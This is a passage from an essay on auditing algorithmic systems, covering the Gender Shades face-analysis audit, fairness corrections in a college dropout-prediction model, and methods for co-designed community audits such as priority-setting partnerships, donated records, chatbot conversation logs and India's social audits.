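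Computing research's third role is rebuttal, which means showing what technology can't do. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement planned to use an algorithm to predict whether visa applicants would contribute positively to society. A group of computing scholars told the agency that no computational method could assess this reliably, and the agency later abandoned the plan. But objecting that a technology doesn't work can sound like a request to improve it. Kevin Haggerty observed this in campaigns against surveillance cameras, where opponents who criticized the cameras' poor performance had less to say about cameras that worked perfectly.

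Finally, computing can stand for a larger problem, a role Abebe and colleagues call synecdoche. Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* describes software that rations welfare and housing, but her main concern is poverty, which more people will probably read about because the book is about algorithms. Attention to the technology can also mislead. Technology critics condemned a Finnish company that paid for prisoners to label articles for an AI system, while others replied that cheap prison labour was nothing new.

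These examples show what computing research can do, but the critics were mostly objecting to typical work in the field. Training another model on the Broward County records doesn't diagnose a tool in use, and it rarely clarifies a public goal or rebuts anyone's claim. The four roles therefore work better as a standard for choosing projects than as a defence of the whole field.

### Gender Shades

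Both sides of the dispute cite Gender Shades, a 2018 audit of products that have since changed, in support of their positions. The audit grew out of the experiences Buolamwini describes in *When the Robot Doesn't See Dark Skin*, where she recalls having to use her white roommate's face to finish a college assignment because the software couldn't detect her own. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2015, she built a mirror that projected images onto the viewer's face, but it couldn't keep track of hers until she put on a white Halloween mask. After describing this in a talk, she thought someone might check her claims, so she ran her profile photograph through several companies' systems. Most found no face, and the rest labelled her male.

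A system could fail on a single photograph because of bad lighting, and the existing test sets offered little help. For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) labelled the skin types in two of these sets and found that light-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other. The first, a US government benchmark of 500 people, included only about 22 dark-skinned women.

Buolamwini and Gebru built a new set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament and with mostly dark-skinned or mostly light-skinned populations. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point scale, and Buolamwini and Gebru grouped the three lighter types and the three darker ones. In April and May 2017 they tested the gender-labelling products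 of Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. The products mislabelled these shares of each group:

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

IBM's product mislabelled about 94 of the 271 darker-skinned women and one of the 385 lighter-skinned men. A customer who saw only its overall accuracy of 87.9% would not have known about this disparity. Splitting the results by skin type alone would also have been misleading, since Face++ did equally well on darker-skinned and lighter-skinned men.

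The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which could have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on South Africa alone, where the portraits were of good quality and skin types varied. In the South African portraits, the products still mislabelled 23.8% to 36.0% of darker-skinned women, and all of Microsoft's errors were on darker-skinned women. The audit couldn't show that skin tone itself caused the errors. Facial shapes or hairstyles that were rare in the companies' training data might also have contributed.

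Microsoft and IBM released new versions of their software within six months of the first audit's publication. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft and 17% for IBM. Amazon's software, which the first audit had not included, mislabelled 31% of them. IBM had reported an error rate of 3.5% from its own version of the test, but it counted only answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. IBM and the auditors had both described their methods, so outsiders could see why their figures differed.

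*Saving Face* (2020) provides some evidence that the companies did not simply tune their products to the parliamentary portraits. On a different set of faces, the gap between the best and worst groups was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.50 for Amazon, both of which had been publicly audited by then, compared with 19.1 points for Clarifai. But large gaps remained on other tasks, which suggests that companies may fix only what auditors publicly test.

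Many later audits of image software grew out of the study, according to *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of the field. Members of Congress called for regulation of police face recognition, and several American cities banned it. Researchers and campaigners had also pressed for such limits, so these changes can't be credited to the audit alone. Buolamwini warned that more accurate software could still be used for racial profiling and mass surveillance.

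Critics can reasonably cite the study in support of their view, because the researchers' experience both prompted the measurement and shaped it. NIST had already tested gender-labelling software and found that it performed worse on women. NIST used country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity, but none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean. Gebru writes that both researchers' life experience led them to split the results by skin type and gender together. She also connects their distrust of racial labels to being two Black women, one darker-skinned and one lighter-skinned.

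Defenders can reply that Buolamwini's story had been public since 2016, and that the companies released new versions after the error rates appeared. The mirror had failed to find her face, whereas the audit tested how products labelled gender. The result was credible because a company that doubted it could check it, since the portraits were public and the products were on sale. Its credibility didn't come from independence in the usual sense, as Gebru worked for Microsoft's research arm when the study named Microsoft's product. The case can't settle who should do such work when the people with the experience and the people with the training are different.

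### Fairness corrections in a student early-warning system

The defence is harder to sustain in a more recent case, because methods for removing unfairness use the same measures that researchers use to find it. Many colleges buy early-warning systems that predict which students are likely to drop out, so that advisers can contact them. The vendor usually controls the model, so the college can only adjust its predictions. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, tested six methods for making such adjustments fairer.

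They used the records of 168,550 students who had entered a public college in Ontario, Canada, over 15 years. Since they couldn't experiment on the vendor's model, they trained a similar one on half of the records and used a quarter to calibrate its predictions. They then tested the corrections on the remaining 42,138 students. The model could miss a struggling student, who would then get no call from an adviser, or flag a student who was going to succeed anyway. The table shows some of the results:

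| | Struggling students missed | Successful students flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Women, no correction | 56% | 3% |
| Women, bias scores | 84% | under 1% |
| Men, no correction | 41% | 7% |
| Men, bias scores | 73% | under 1% |
| International students, no correction | 56% | 2% |
| International students, bias mitigation | 77% | 1% |
| International students, equal selection | 9% | 50% |
| Domestic students, no correction | 44% | 8% |
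| Domestic students, bias mitigation | 44% | 8% |
| Domestic students, equal selection | 16% | 37% |

The bias-scores method aimed to recognise successful men and women equally often. It reduced that gap from 3.5 percentage points to 0.3 by predicting success for far more people, including thousands who went on to struggle. The gap in how often the model identified struggling men and women also shrank, from 15.5 points to 10.3, but the model missed many more of both. A dashboard showing only these gaps would show an improvement in each. McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for cases like this, where the metrics converge while the errors that affect people persist or get worse.

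Bias mitigation failed differently because, as McConvey and colleagues had set it up, it treated the smaller group as the disadvantaged one. That group was international students, but the model already predicted success for 92% of them, compared with 76% of domestic students. All 706 changes moved international students off the list for help. Another method, which relabelled borderline cases, had the same flaw. When the researchers set it to favour the group with the lower predicted success rate, it nearly halved the gap but missed 50% of struggling domestic students, up from 44%.

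Equal selection gave each group nearly the same flag rate by flagging about half of all students. With 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term. The remaining two methods changed little. One altered only 23 predictions for age groups and none for gender or residency.

Some of these failures may come from the set-up. The model was a replica, the data came from one college, and McConvey and colleagues had to adapt several of the published methods. They also chose the rule about group size themselves, and a careful college might notice it. The bias-scores result is harder to attribute to the set-up, because the method met the target it was given.

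The study still supports the argument from aggregate evidence. A struggling student whom the system misses gets no call and cannot know that a fairness correction was responsible. Only a count of errors by group revealed the correction's effect. The study therefore used metrics to show that metric-based corrections had failed, which is roughly the diagnostic role that Abebe and colleagues had in mind.

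### What the defence concedes

Error rates are hard to measure for small groups. The college put non-binary students, people who declined to state a gender and people with missing data into one category, which had only 154 members in 15 years of records and 42 in the test data. The uncorrected model correctly identified 67% of the successful students in this category, compared with more than 90% of successful women and men. With so few students, the true figure is very uncertain, and interviewing them might reveal more than collecting another decade of records.

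The data also could not show which group deserved the correction. McConvey and colleagues argue that neither group size nor predicted success can settle this, and suggest that colleges define disadvantage together with students and staff. They also propose student boards with authority over fairness criteria. The college's definition of failure has similar problems, because it does not distinguish between students who ran out of money, transferred elsewhere or failed every course. Abebe and colleagues likewise accept that researchers often measure what existing data make easy to measure, and that understanding how an organisation uses a system takes fieldwork as well as computation.

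Defenders of formal fairness research don't accept that participation can replace it. They see participation as a way of making rules, which leaves open what the rules should be. A student board in Ontario would still have to decide how many struggling students it was willing to miss to keep the advisers' lists short, and it would need the error rates to decide.

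## The case for co-design: who takes part, what is asked, how it is measured and who controls the findings

If the Ontario college gave students such a board, it would have to decide who sat on it. The board would also have to work within earlier decisions, including a definition of failure that ignores its causes and the choice of a call from an adviser as the remedy. Students could decide only whether to miss more cases or make the call list longer. Advocates of co-designed audits want affected people to help make those earlier decisions, which determine much of what an audit can find.

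Advocates of co-design argue that affected people know about harms an auditor can miss: a claimant whose payments have stopped knows about the twenty-week wait, while an investigator with a table of flags may never hear of it. Advocates also argue that deciding which harm matters most is a value judgment, and that statistical training doesn't give anyone a better claim to make it. A team that accepts both arguments still has to choose participants, questions and measures, and agree on what happens to the results. It can share some of these decisions with affected people and keep others.

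### Who takes part

The quickest way to find participants is to ask an organisation that already represents them. In Seattle, university researchers worked with the state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and two of its existing allies to build the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, a set of printed guides for questioning public technology. The allies were Densho, which preserves the history of the incarceration of Japanese Americans during the Second World War, and the Washington branch of the Council on American-Islamic Relations (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2021, *An Action-Oriented AI Policy Toolkit for Technology Audits*). The three organisations had members and joint campaigns, and their staff could keep commenting on drafts.

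Outsiders may need a personal introduction to find a community partner. *Community-driven data science practices* (Barreda, Diaz Eaton and colleagues, 2026) describes how a research programme at Brown University found one in Olneyville, a flood-prone neighbourhood of Providence, Rhode Island, where many immigrant families live. One organiser's sister worked in the environmental field and set up a lunch with the director of a local river group. Many other non-profits were struggling after the pandemic and had no time for a vague proposal.

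Recruiting through a claimants' organisation biases who takes part, because it attracts people with the time and confidence to fight a decision and hears less from those who gave up. The organisation also has its own campaigns, and may steer the audit towards questions that help those campaigns.

An open call lets anyone volunteer, but some people are much more likely to. The James Lind Alliance, a British non-profit that helps patients, carers and clinicians choose questions for medical research, relies heavily on open calls. *Setting research priorities for palliative and end-of-life care* (Hudson, Ashcroft and colleagues, 2026) reports on one that drew 1,032 usable responses. Of the respondents, 80% were women and 89% were white. Only 92 were living with a life-limiting illness, compared with 527 health and social care professionals. The last and most important step was a workshop where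 twenty people set the final ranking. Eleven were professionals, nine were carers or bereaved relatives and friends, and none had a life-limiting illness. Illness itself must explain some of the low participation by people living with these conditions.

A second example shows how a minority's concern can be left out of the final priorities even when organisers look for it. Sloane, Waterfield and colleagues (2026), in *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland*, asked the public and professionals to vote on questions about emergency care for children. Professionals ranked a question about care for patients with darker skin high and the public ranked it lower, probably because only 13 of the 144 patients and relatives who voted came from ethnic groups other than white, while the professionals were more ethnically varied. When the organisers counted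 only respondents from those ethnic groups, the question rose to fifth, so the professionals' votes were a better guide to a minority's priorities than the votes of the members of the public who were easiest to reach. The organisers told the final workshop about this, but most people there were also white, and the question isn't among the published top ten.

Random selection avoids some of this. The benefits office could invite people drawn at random from its list of claimants, which would reach those who never answer open calls, although many would decline. But a small panel can miss a small group. If 5% of claimants are deaf, a random panel of 20 has a 36% chance of including no deaf person (0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times). Getting that chance below 5% would take 59 members. Reserving seats solves the problem with fewer members, but somebody has to decide which groups get them. The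 office's list also leaves out everyone who has stopped applying. Unlike a random panel that disbands after the audit, an organisation can keep pressing the office to act on the results.

A team could therefore mix the methods. It could give the claimants' organisation some of the seats, draw others by lot, and use food banks or advice centres to look for people who have left the system. This takes longer, and the members will have less in common.

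### Pay, timing and disagreement

Unpaid work favours people who can afford to do it. The Seattle team paid the activists who reviewed its drafts, and parents on the steering group for children's emergency care were paid in line with national guidance. The 26 students in a two-week study of ChatGPT were instead entered in a raffle for six $50 gift cards, an average of less than $12 per student, and most won nothing. A benefits office may count an audit fee as income and reduce a claimant's payments, so an audit team should settle this with the office before offering anyone money.

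Meeting times can also exclude people. Sloane and colleagues wanted children and teenagers on their steering group, but it met during school hours. They instead consulted a separate young people's group in the evenings. Its members could comment on the survey and the wording of questions but did not take part in the steering group's decisions.

Once a group has assembled, its members may disagree about whether there is a harm. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), Zhao, Cha and colleagues held four one-hour workshops in March 2025 to design tools that teachers could use to audit chatbot output. The participants were 22 teachers at two public elementary schools in Hawai'i, where the state requires schools to teach Hawaiian language and culture. Fifteen of the teachers already used AI in their teaching, and each of the 22 received a $40 gift card.

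The researchers showed the teachers a maths puzzle about picking pineapples, which a chatbot had written for pupils in Honolulu. Most found it offensive because pineapple plantations played a part in the colonisation of Hawai'i, but some teachers in the second workshop saw no bias in it. The researchers also showed a faulty AI-generated picture of an *'ohe kāpala*, a carved bamboo stamp for decorating cloth. The teachers in the second workshop had never heard of the object. In the fourth workshop, a Native Hawaiian participant rejected the picture but predicted that new teachers from the mainland would use it without questioning it.

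A majority vote on such examples would partly reflect how many voters had recently arrived. Zhao and colleagues suggest that users pass doubtful cases to more experienced community members. This uses their knowledge well, but it gives a few people unpaid work, and somebody has to choose them. An audit could also publish how the vote split and who was on each side. Readers would then learn that many people who don't know the history miss a harm that is plain to those who do, which is probably more useful than a single verdict.

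### Asking before choosing a system

Many audits start with a system, often because outsiders can get data about it. A benefits office, for example, might offer its fraud model for inspection when claimants are more worried about the software that calculates their rent allowance. Interviewing the people affected before choosing a system can prevent this. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) audited the videos that YouTube recommends to children in Kyrgyzstan. Its researchers hadn't built race into the experiment, so they found only in a later analysis that the recommended videos showed more Slavic than Central Asian people. They also tried to repeat the audit in Haiti, Algeria and Ukraine. They advise others to do interviews or find community partners first, so that an audit measures what people are worried about.

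Opening the first interview with "What worries you about AI?" tends to produce a long list with no obvious use. Before meeting the river group in Providence, one of the mathematicians had learned to ask what argument its members kept making and whether data would help them win it. This approach leads to research questions that somebody will use, but it favours people who are already arguing with an official and can make the team look partisan. Sometimes the community approaches the researchers first. Barreda and colleagues describe a project on small-town policing that began when residents requested an analysis of their town's police data.

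### How activists became the users of the Seattle toolkit

In Seattle, the partner organisations changed the purpose of the project. The city had strengthened its surveillance law in 2017, which required it to list its surveillance technologies publicly, report on the effects of each and hear public comments before the city council decided whether to approve it. But the law did not address biased algorithms, and officials could miss them. Researchers in one large American city had found that the staff applying its surveillance law thought none of the technologies they oversaw were algorithmic. A licence plate reader, for instance, looks like a camera, but its software reads the number and checks it against a list of wanted vehicles. Some readers do not check the issuing state, so they can confuse a car from Arizona with one from Pennsylvania.

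In *A Toolkit for Algorithmic Equity and Community Empowerment*, Katell, Young and colleagues describe planning a guide mainly for state and local government employees, which they thought campaigners might also find useful. Their partners wanted something their own members could take into meetings with those officials. During 2019 the team made activists the intended users and cut much of the technical explanation. They replaced lessons on machine learning with questions, such as whether operators learn how accurate the system is.

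The partners also changed the tone of the questions. A researcher might want to show an official that two goals conflict, such as making face recognition equally accurate for everyone and reducing surveillance. The partners preferred tough questions that an official could answer over ones that would merely "stump" the official, because an answer would give them something to act on. Three panels then reviewed the drafts, one each of racial justice activists, immigrants' rights activists and activists for people who had been in prison. The researchers shortened and simplified the material in response.

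The finished toolkit has a flowchart for recognising an automated decision system, a questionnaire for officials and vendors, a worksheet for comparing a system's stated purpose with its possible misuse, and a map of technical terms. It contains no recommendation on whether a city should ban any technology. The ACLU published it in May 2020, and a month later members of its coalition tried it on a pretrial risk tool, a face recognition app and a contact-tracing app in a one-hour online meeting. Most said the questionnaire was very useful for their policy work, and two people campaigning at state level said they would use the toolkit in that work.

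That is reasonable evidence that activists could use the toolkit, though it comes from a single meeting run by the organisation that had helped pay for the work. It doesn't show that any official gave a better answer or that any city rejected a system. The change also meant less help for officials who can't recognise the algorithms in their own equipment, and they need it too. *Toward situated interventions for algorithmic equity* (Katell et al., 2020) adds that community organisations gained more from local material than from material that would work in any city. A group elsewhere would therefore have to repeat some of the work.

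### Priority-setting partnerships in health research

Some questions will be left out of any audit, so the group needs a way to rank them. Health researchers have used the James Lind Alliance's method for this more than two hundred times. It has seven steps, and the recent project on children's emergency care went through them in ten months:

1. The organisers formed a steering group of 20, with four parents, 15 clinicians and one academic researcher.
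2. An open survey asked what research should focus on. With its pilot, it drew 655 questions from 338 people.
3. The group removed 145 questions as out of scope and merged the rest into 70.
4. Reviewers searched the medical literature for each one. They dropped three that research had already answered, and further merging left 46.
5. In a second survey, 542 people each picked ten questions.
6. Twelve patients and carers and 15 professionals met online over two half-days to rank the leading 18.
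7. The organisers published the top ten.

The fifth step has a useful safeguard against professionals controlling the shortlist. They cast 73% of the votes and would have controlled it under a simple count, but the organisers ranked the two groups' choices separately and averaged the results, which gave 144 patients and relatives the same weight as 398 professionals. Under the James Lind Alliance's rules, researchers who aren't clinicians also can't vote, though they may help with everything else, and organisations with a significant commercial interest can't take part. Each partnership must record how it handled every submitted question, through to the final list, so that anyone can check what happened to theirs. An audit of the benefits office could adopt all these safeguards, with claimants and caseworkers voting separately and the software vendor excluded.

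Different groups often care about very different questions. In the end-of-life partnership, patients, carers and relatives ranked the treatment of restlessness and delirium 8th, while professionals ranked it 24th. Professionals ranked the needs of people with several illnesses 20th, while those with lived experience ranked them 33rd. The workshop then moved the question about several illnesses up to 5th. Professionals held 11 of the 20 places at the workshop, which may have helped that question rise, but they had more strongly favoured a question about why people's wishes aren't followed, and it finished only 19th. Discussion seems to have changed minds in ways that were not predictable from either group's vote.

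In 2000, Tallon and colleagues found that researchers studying arthritis of the knee mostly tested drugs, while patients and clinicians wanted better evidence on physiotherapy, surgery and ways of coping. That finding helped to inspire the James Lind Alliance. A larger study, *Patients', clinicians' and the research communities' priorities for treatment research* (Crowe, Fenton and colleagues, 2015), covered the Alliance's first 14 partnerships, on conditions from asthma to schizophrenia. It compared the treatments in their priority lists with those in random samples of trials that recruited patients in Britain over roughly the same period. The table uses Crowe and colleagues' corrected figures.

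| Type of treatment | Priorities of patients and clinicians | Non-commercial trials | Commercial trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and vaccines | 18% | 37% | 86% |
| Surgery, radiotherapy, devices and diagnosis | 23% | 31% | 11% |
| Exercise, psychological therapy, education, social care and other | 59% | 32% | 3% |

Drug companies can be expected to test drugs, so the non-commercial trials, which charities and public bodies fund, matter more. Even in these trials, drugs featured twice as often as in the priority lists. The method may explain some of the gap. The trial registry probably misses some research on other treatments, since trials aren't always the best way to study them, and clinicians helped to write the priority lists, so the lists don't reflect patients' views alone. One of the researchers, Iain Chalmers, also had a stake in the result because he was based at the James Lind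 Initiative. But these problems can't easily explain such a large difference across 14 conditions.

Crowe and colleagues suggest that drug trials are easier to design, and that some questions never occur to researchers. In the asthma partnership, for example, patients and clinicians were enthusiastic about breathing exercises. A leading researcher in the field said that nobody would have identified the subject without these patients and clinicians, and a funder later paid for a trial.

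Choosing a question doesn't ensure that anyone answers it. Hudson and colleagues checked all 83 questions from an earlier end-of-life care partnership that finished in 2015. Eight years later, published reviews had partly answered 20 and fully answered none. By contrast, researchers have addressed most of the 2015 list for children's emergency care. Healthcare professionals wrote that list without patients, through the network that then carried out the research. The two fields differ in other ways, and end-of-life care received only 0.23% of British health research funding in 2022. Even so, the difference suggests that questions get answered when the people who choose them can also do the research.

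Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020) note in *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?* that few studies have examined how partnerships plan for the work that follows their final list of priorities. Progress is also hard to measure because the large funders in Britain, Canada and the United States don't appear to report how much of their research addresses patients' priorities, according to *Identifying Common Patient-Oriented Priorities for Child and Adolescent Health Research and Care* (2025). An audit team can reduce the risk that its list goes unused by getting staff and money committed before it asks anyone to vote.

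The method is also slow. The end-of-life partnership took 21 months, and a benefits office might replace its model in that time. Merging questions can also make them less specific, as Sloane and colleagues admit. "Why did my payments stop when I moved in with my mother?" might become "How does the office handle changes of household?", which is harder to test. For a small audit, a dozen interviews and one ranked vote may be enough.

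### Turning a complaint into a measurement

Suppose claimants choose this complaint: "They go after you as soon as you move house." Investigators can't test it until they and the claimants agree what it means. They might ask whether honest claimants who moved in the past year lost payments more often than honest claimants who didn't. If 12% of the movers and 6% of the others lost payments, the claimants were right by this measure. But the office might prefer to compare the model with the caseworkers it replaced. If the caseworkers wrongly stopped payments to 20% of movers, the model is an improvement by that measure.

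Both comparisons are accurate, but the first fits the complaint because the claimants asked whether the office treats movers worse than their neighbours. The second would matter if someone proposed going back to caseworkers. The two sides should agree on which comparison to use before anyone sees the data, because each side will know which one it prefers once the results are known.

Investigators also need enough cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 12% and 6%, they would need the files of about 350 honest claimants in each group. A claimants' organisation with 40 willing members can show how the harm happens but has too few cases to establish how common it is.

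People without training may need help to describe a harm. A harm taxonomy, a list of kinds of harm, can give them a starting point. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), community members without auditing experience used one with guided questions to identify concrete harms from their own lives, though they judged hypothetical scenarios, not a system in use. A ready-made list can also steer people towards what its makers expected, so the team should leave room for harms that fit none of its categories.

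### Records, test accounts and conversation logs

If the office refuses to share its files, claimants can make subject access requests and donate the copies. Uber drivers did the same for the audit in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), whose questions they helped to shape. Donated records are real, and each donor can explain what happened, but people with a grievance are more likely to donate. Suppose the office wrongly stopped payments to 10% of honest claimants, and those people were five times as likely as the others to donate their records. The wrongly stopped cases would then make up 36% of the donations (0.5 ÷ 1.4), and an investigator unaware of the difference in willingness would overstate the rate of wrongful stops more than threefold.

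Test accounts avoid this because investigators create them. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, describes the usual procedure. Investigators decide on the question, invent user profiles and script actions for each one, such as watching or liking certain videos. They then compare what the platform shows to each profile. If two profiles differ only in age, a difference in the advertisements probably comes from age. Affected people can make the profiles more realistic, since they know what a 13-year-old or a Kyrgyz child watches. But an invented user can't report being upset or losing money, and the method doesn't suit every system, since sending the benefits office a fictitious claim, for example, would be fraud.

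Conversation logs suit chatbots because much depends on what the user wanted, and satisfaction ratings record only part of this. For *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that links the full transcript of a ChatGPT conversation with the user's own account of its purpose and result. Twenty-six college students used it for two weeks and submitted 206 reports, of which the researchers could analyse 194. The students rated the conversations 4.19 out of 5 on average, but their own notes or ratings showed that 45 of the 194 (about 23%) had failed in some way. Only about 12 conversations were rated 1 or 2, so most of the failed ones were rated 3 or higher.

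One student sent 16 follow-up messages and rated the conversation 4, but noted that around a tenth of the answers were inaccurate. Overall, conversations with follow-up messages failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for single exchanges. A company that treats long conversations as a sign of interest might be counting people who are struggling to get a usable answer.

The 23.1% doesn't measure how often ChatGPT fails students, because they chose which conversations to submit and the researchers had asked for ones worth reflecting on. The users' notes are still valuable, because a reader of the transcript alone would have missed many of the failures. Ojewale and colleagues propose also collecting a random sample of conversations, which would show how far self-selection distorts the rate. People would have to give up some privacy to share conversations they hadn't picked.

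Ojewale and colleagues call their approach community-centred but concede that the research team wrote the form and defined the kinds of failure. By the definitions used here, the trial was a user audit. Other groups can change the form to suit their own questions, and the researchers recommend that participants design it before data collection begins.

### When the source matters more than the answer

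The Hawai'i workshops raised a concern that is harder to measure. Teachers worried that chatbots mixed up *mo'olelo*, the traditional stories that state standards require pupils to learn. One teacher asked ChatGPT about a story in which Maui finds the islands and got parts of another, in which he captures the sun. An auditor could check that against a book, but teachers in the fourth workshop, at a school that teaches in Hawaiian, said that stories and proverbs often have no single correct version. They wanted to trace the line of teachers behind an author, which Zhao and colleagues call the genealogy of a source, so that they could decide whether to trust the source.

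Ordinary fact-checking tools and citations wouldn't meet this request, because the tools look for a right answer and the citations name a document. The teachers' idea does suggest a measure, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that someone can trace to a recognised teacher. Building it would take a lot of work, because many sources aren't online, people would have to record who taught whom, and somebody would have to decide which teachers count. The researchers sketched a browser extension that would do this, but nobody built or tested one in the four hours of workshops. An expert would probably have missed the teachers' idea, but it hasn't yet been shown to work as an audit.

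Teachers in two workshops wanted a display of which perspectives an answer included and which it left out. A chatbot had presented Captain Cook as a great navigator without mentioning the harm he did in Hawai'i. Software can look for a viewpoint that someone has described to it, but it can't list every viewpoint that might be missing, so people would have to supply the list. Zhao and colleagues also warn that such a display could present a falsehood about colonisation as just another perspective. Whoever writes the list would therefore have to separate legitimate perspectives from false claims.

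### Written agreements about data and publication

The genealogy tool would depend on resources that teachers in the fourth workshop had written for Hawaiian-language classes. The teachers were reluctant to hand these over because they feared that hostile commentators would misuse them online. Their concern was data sovereignty, the principle that a community should own data about itself and govern its use. The researchers proposed keeping the database on local servers, open only to a trusted group, but the workshops disagreed about who should run it. One favoured state education officials, another wanted no government or political involvement, and a third wanted each school to decide for itself. An agreement that "the community" controls the data is therefore incomplete until it names a person or organisation.

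Each option for keeping the audit files has practical drawbacks. A university can usually offer better security and staff to look after the files, but it may then decide who reuses them. If a claimants' organisation keeps them, it takes on the legal duties and storage costs. An independent custodian could hold them on written instructions from both sides, but this is slower and means paying a third party.

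The two sides are most likely to disagree over publication. If both must consent, either can block the report. A community veto over results would also make the audit less convincing, because readers couldn't tell whether it had been used to suppress an awkward figure. HireVue's audit raised a similar doubt when the company chose what to exclude. The team could instead list its main analyses in advance and publish all of them after a fixed period for comments. It could limit vetoes to personal stories, quotations and figures about groups so small that readers might identify someone.

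Participants should also be able to withdraw their data. Users of MonitrLLM can view and delete their reports at any time. Deleting a report from a database is easy, but nobody can remove one person's record from a percentage that has already been published. An agreement should therefore set a final date for withdrawal. It should also say what happens if many people withdraw, because the remaining records may no longer represent the group. Software can't settle these matters, and Ojewale and colleagues, who released their system for anyone to run, acknowledge that it is still unresolved who owns the data and who must act on the findings.

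### India's public hearings

A team can publish its findings and still get no response. In India, organisers of social audits address this by making officials answer in public. The practice began in rural Rajasthan, where labourers on public works knew that local elites were stealing their wages but couldn't prove it without the official records. An organisation of workers and peasants, the Mazdoor Kisan Shakti Sangathan, campaigned for access to those records and, in the early 1990s, read them out at village meetings, each known as a *jan sunwai*, or public hearing.

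In 2005 the Indian government built social audits into a national law that guaranteed rural households at least 100 days of paid work a year. Sowmya Kidambi, who took part in the early hearings and later ran the audit body in Andhra Pradesh and Telangana, describes how the audits work in BehanBox's *Inside The Radical Promise Of Social Audits Under MGNREGA* (2026). Trained local people, often from labourers' families, first obtain the attendance sheets, payment records and measurements of finished work. They go door to door asking whether each person worked the days on the sheet and received the money, and they inspect the roads or ponds in the records. They then present the results at a hearing attended by workers, villagers and officials, where the officials must explain any discrepancies and promise to correct them.

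Testimony counts as evidence at the hearing. If a woman is recorded as having worked 12 days but says she worked six, the official has to respond in front of neighbours who may know the truth. An accountant checking only the written record might not find the discrepancy.

Officials soon learned to resist by losing the records or keeping the auditors waiting. In Kidambi's state, the head of the rural development department ordered the suspension of anyone who failed to produce records within 48 hours, and the documents began arriving immediately. Some opponents used force. A minister's brother abducted an auditor from a village and released him only after Kidambi, who was listening through the man's phone, threatened to report the kidnapping to the police. Both stories suggest the audits depended on powerful allies as well as public participation.

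Kidambi's best evidence that the social audits had an effect comes from 2022, when the national government sent more than 20 inspection teams to Telangana, often with a day's notice. The teams found few irregularities, all of which the audits had already reported. This is encouraging, but the evidence includes no comparison with similar places that had no audits. Kidambi also has an interest in the success of a system she helped to build, but she is frank about its weaknesses. Officials often delay recovering stolen money, disciplinary cases stay open for years, and the same problems return in the next audit.

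The practice varies widely between states. In 2025–26, Tamil Nadu reported 337,773 financial irregularities and Andhra Pradesh 264,546, while Gujarat reported 93 and Rajasthan, where the hearings began, reported 1,651. Differences in honesty are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Kidambi says that states with very low figures had mostly held weak audits or none, and that local politicians had interfered in some of them. She also accuses the national government of threatening the funds of opposition-run states that audited properly while sparing states run by its own party. If she is right, opposition-run states had a financial incentive to find fewer irregularities.

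Funding is another weak point. The audit units are supposed to be independent, but they depend on the government for funds, and in some years they received none. When auditors from labouring families don't get their daily wage on time, they may have to rely on the officials under audit for meals and transport. The government has since repealed the 2005 law but kept the audits under the scheme that replaced it.

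Kumar and Khullar, researchers at Georgia Tech, want to apply the method to AI. Their *Social Audits of AI* proposes five stages: gathering information, verifying records, helping people make claims, holding a public hearing, and resolving the claims. They planned a 2026 pilot with Noora Health, a health organisation.

The method should work well for checking the facts in a claimant's file. If the benefits office stopped a woman's payments on the grounds that she had not reported a new address, she could come to a hearing with her copy of the letter that reported it. The investigators would still have to present the error rates for each group to show whether the model flags movers too often. Unlike a hearing about road-building, a hearing about benefits also risks revealing to neighbours who had been suspected of fraud. Claimants could let a representative present their cases without names,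 although the office would then find it harder to reply in detail.

For the benefits office, a co-designed audit might divide the decisions like this:

| Decision | Main options | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Organisation's members, open call, random draw | Claimants' organisation for its own seats, a draw for the rest |
| What to ask | Interviews, ranked vote, workshop | Claimants, once investigators have explained what the data can answer |
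| What to compare | Other claimants, another district, the old system | Both sides jointly, before seeing the data |
| How to gather data | Office files, donated records, test accounts, logs | Investigators on method, each donor on their own records |
| Who keeps the data | University, claimants' organisation, independent custodian | Claimants' organisation |
| What to publish | Joint consent, veto, fixed date | Nobody can block the planned results, and each person controls their own story |
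| How the office responds | Private reply, written reply, public hearing | The office, which must give its reasons in public |

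## The case against relying on participation

A benefits office that followed that plan could hear the findings in public, give its reasons and change nothing. Partly for this reason, some people who share the critics' concern about discrimination doubt that participation is the remedy. Several of their objections are to bad practice, which more money, more time or an earlier start could fix. Others would apply even to a perfectly run audit, because the office would still own the system or because, in their view, the system shouldn't exist.

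### Taking part without power

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) point out in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* that machine learning already depends on mass participation, which they call "participation as work". Hundreds of thousands of people took the photographs in ImageNet, a dataset that helped launch modern image recognition, and online pieceworkers labelled them. Anyone who solves a picture puzzle to log in to a website, or carries a phone running Google Maps through traffic, may also be improving a product. Much of this work is unpaid, and many people don't know they are doing it.

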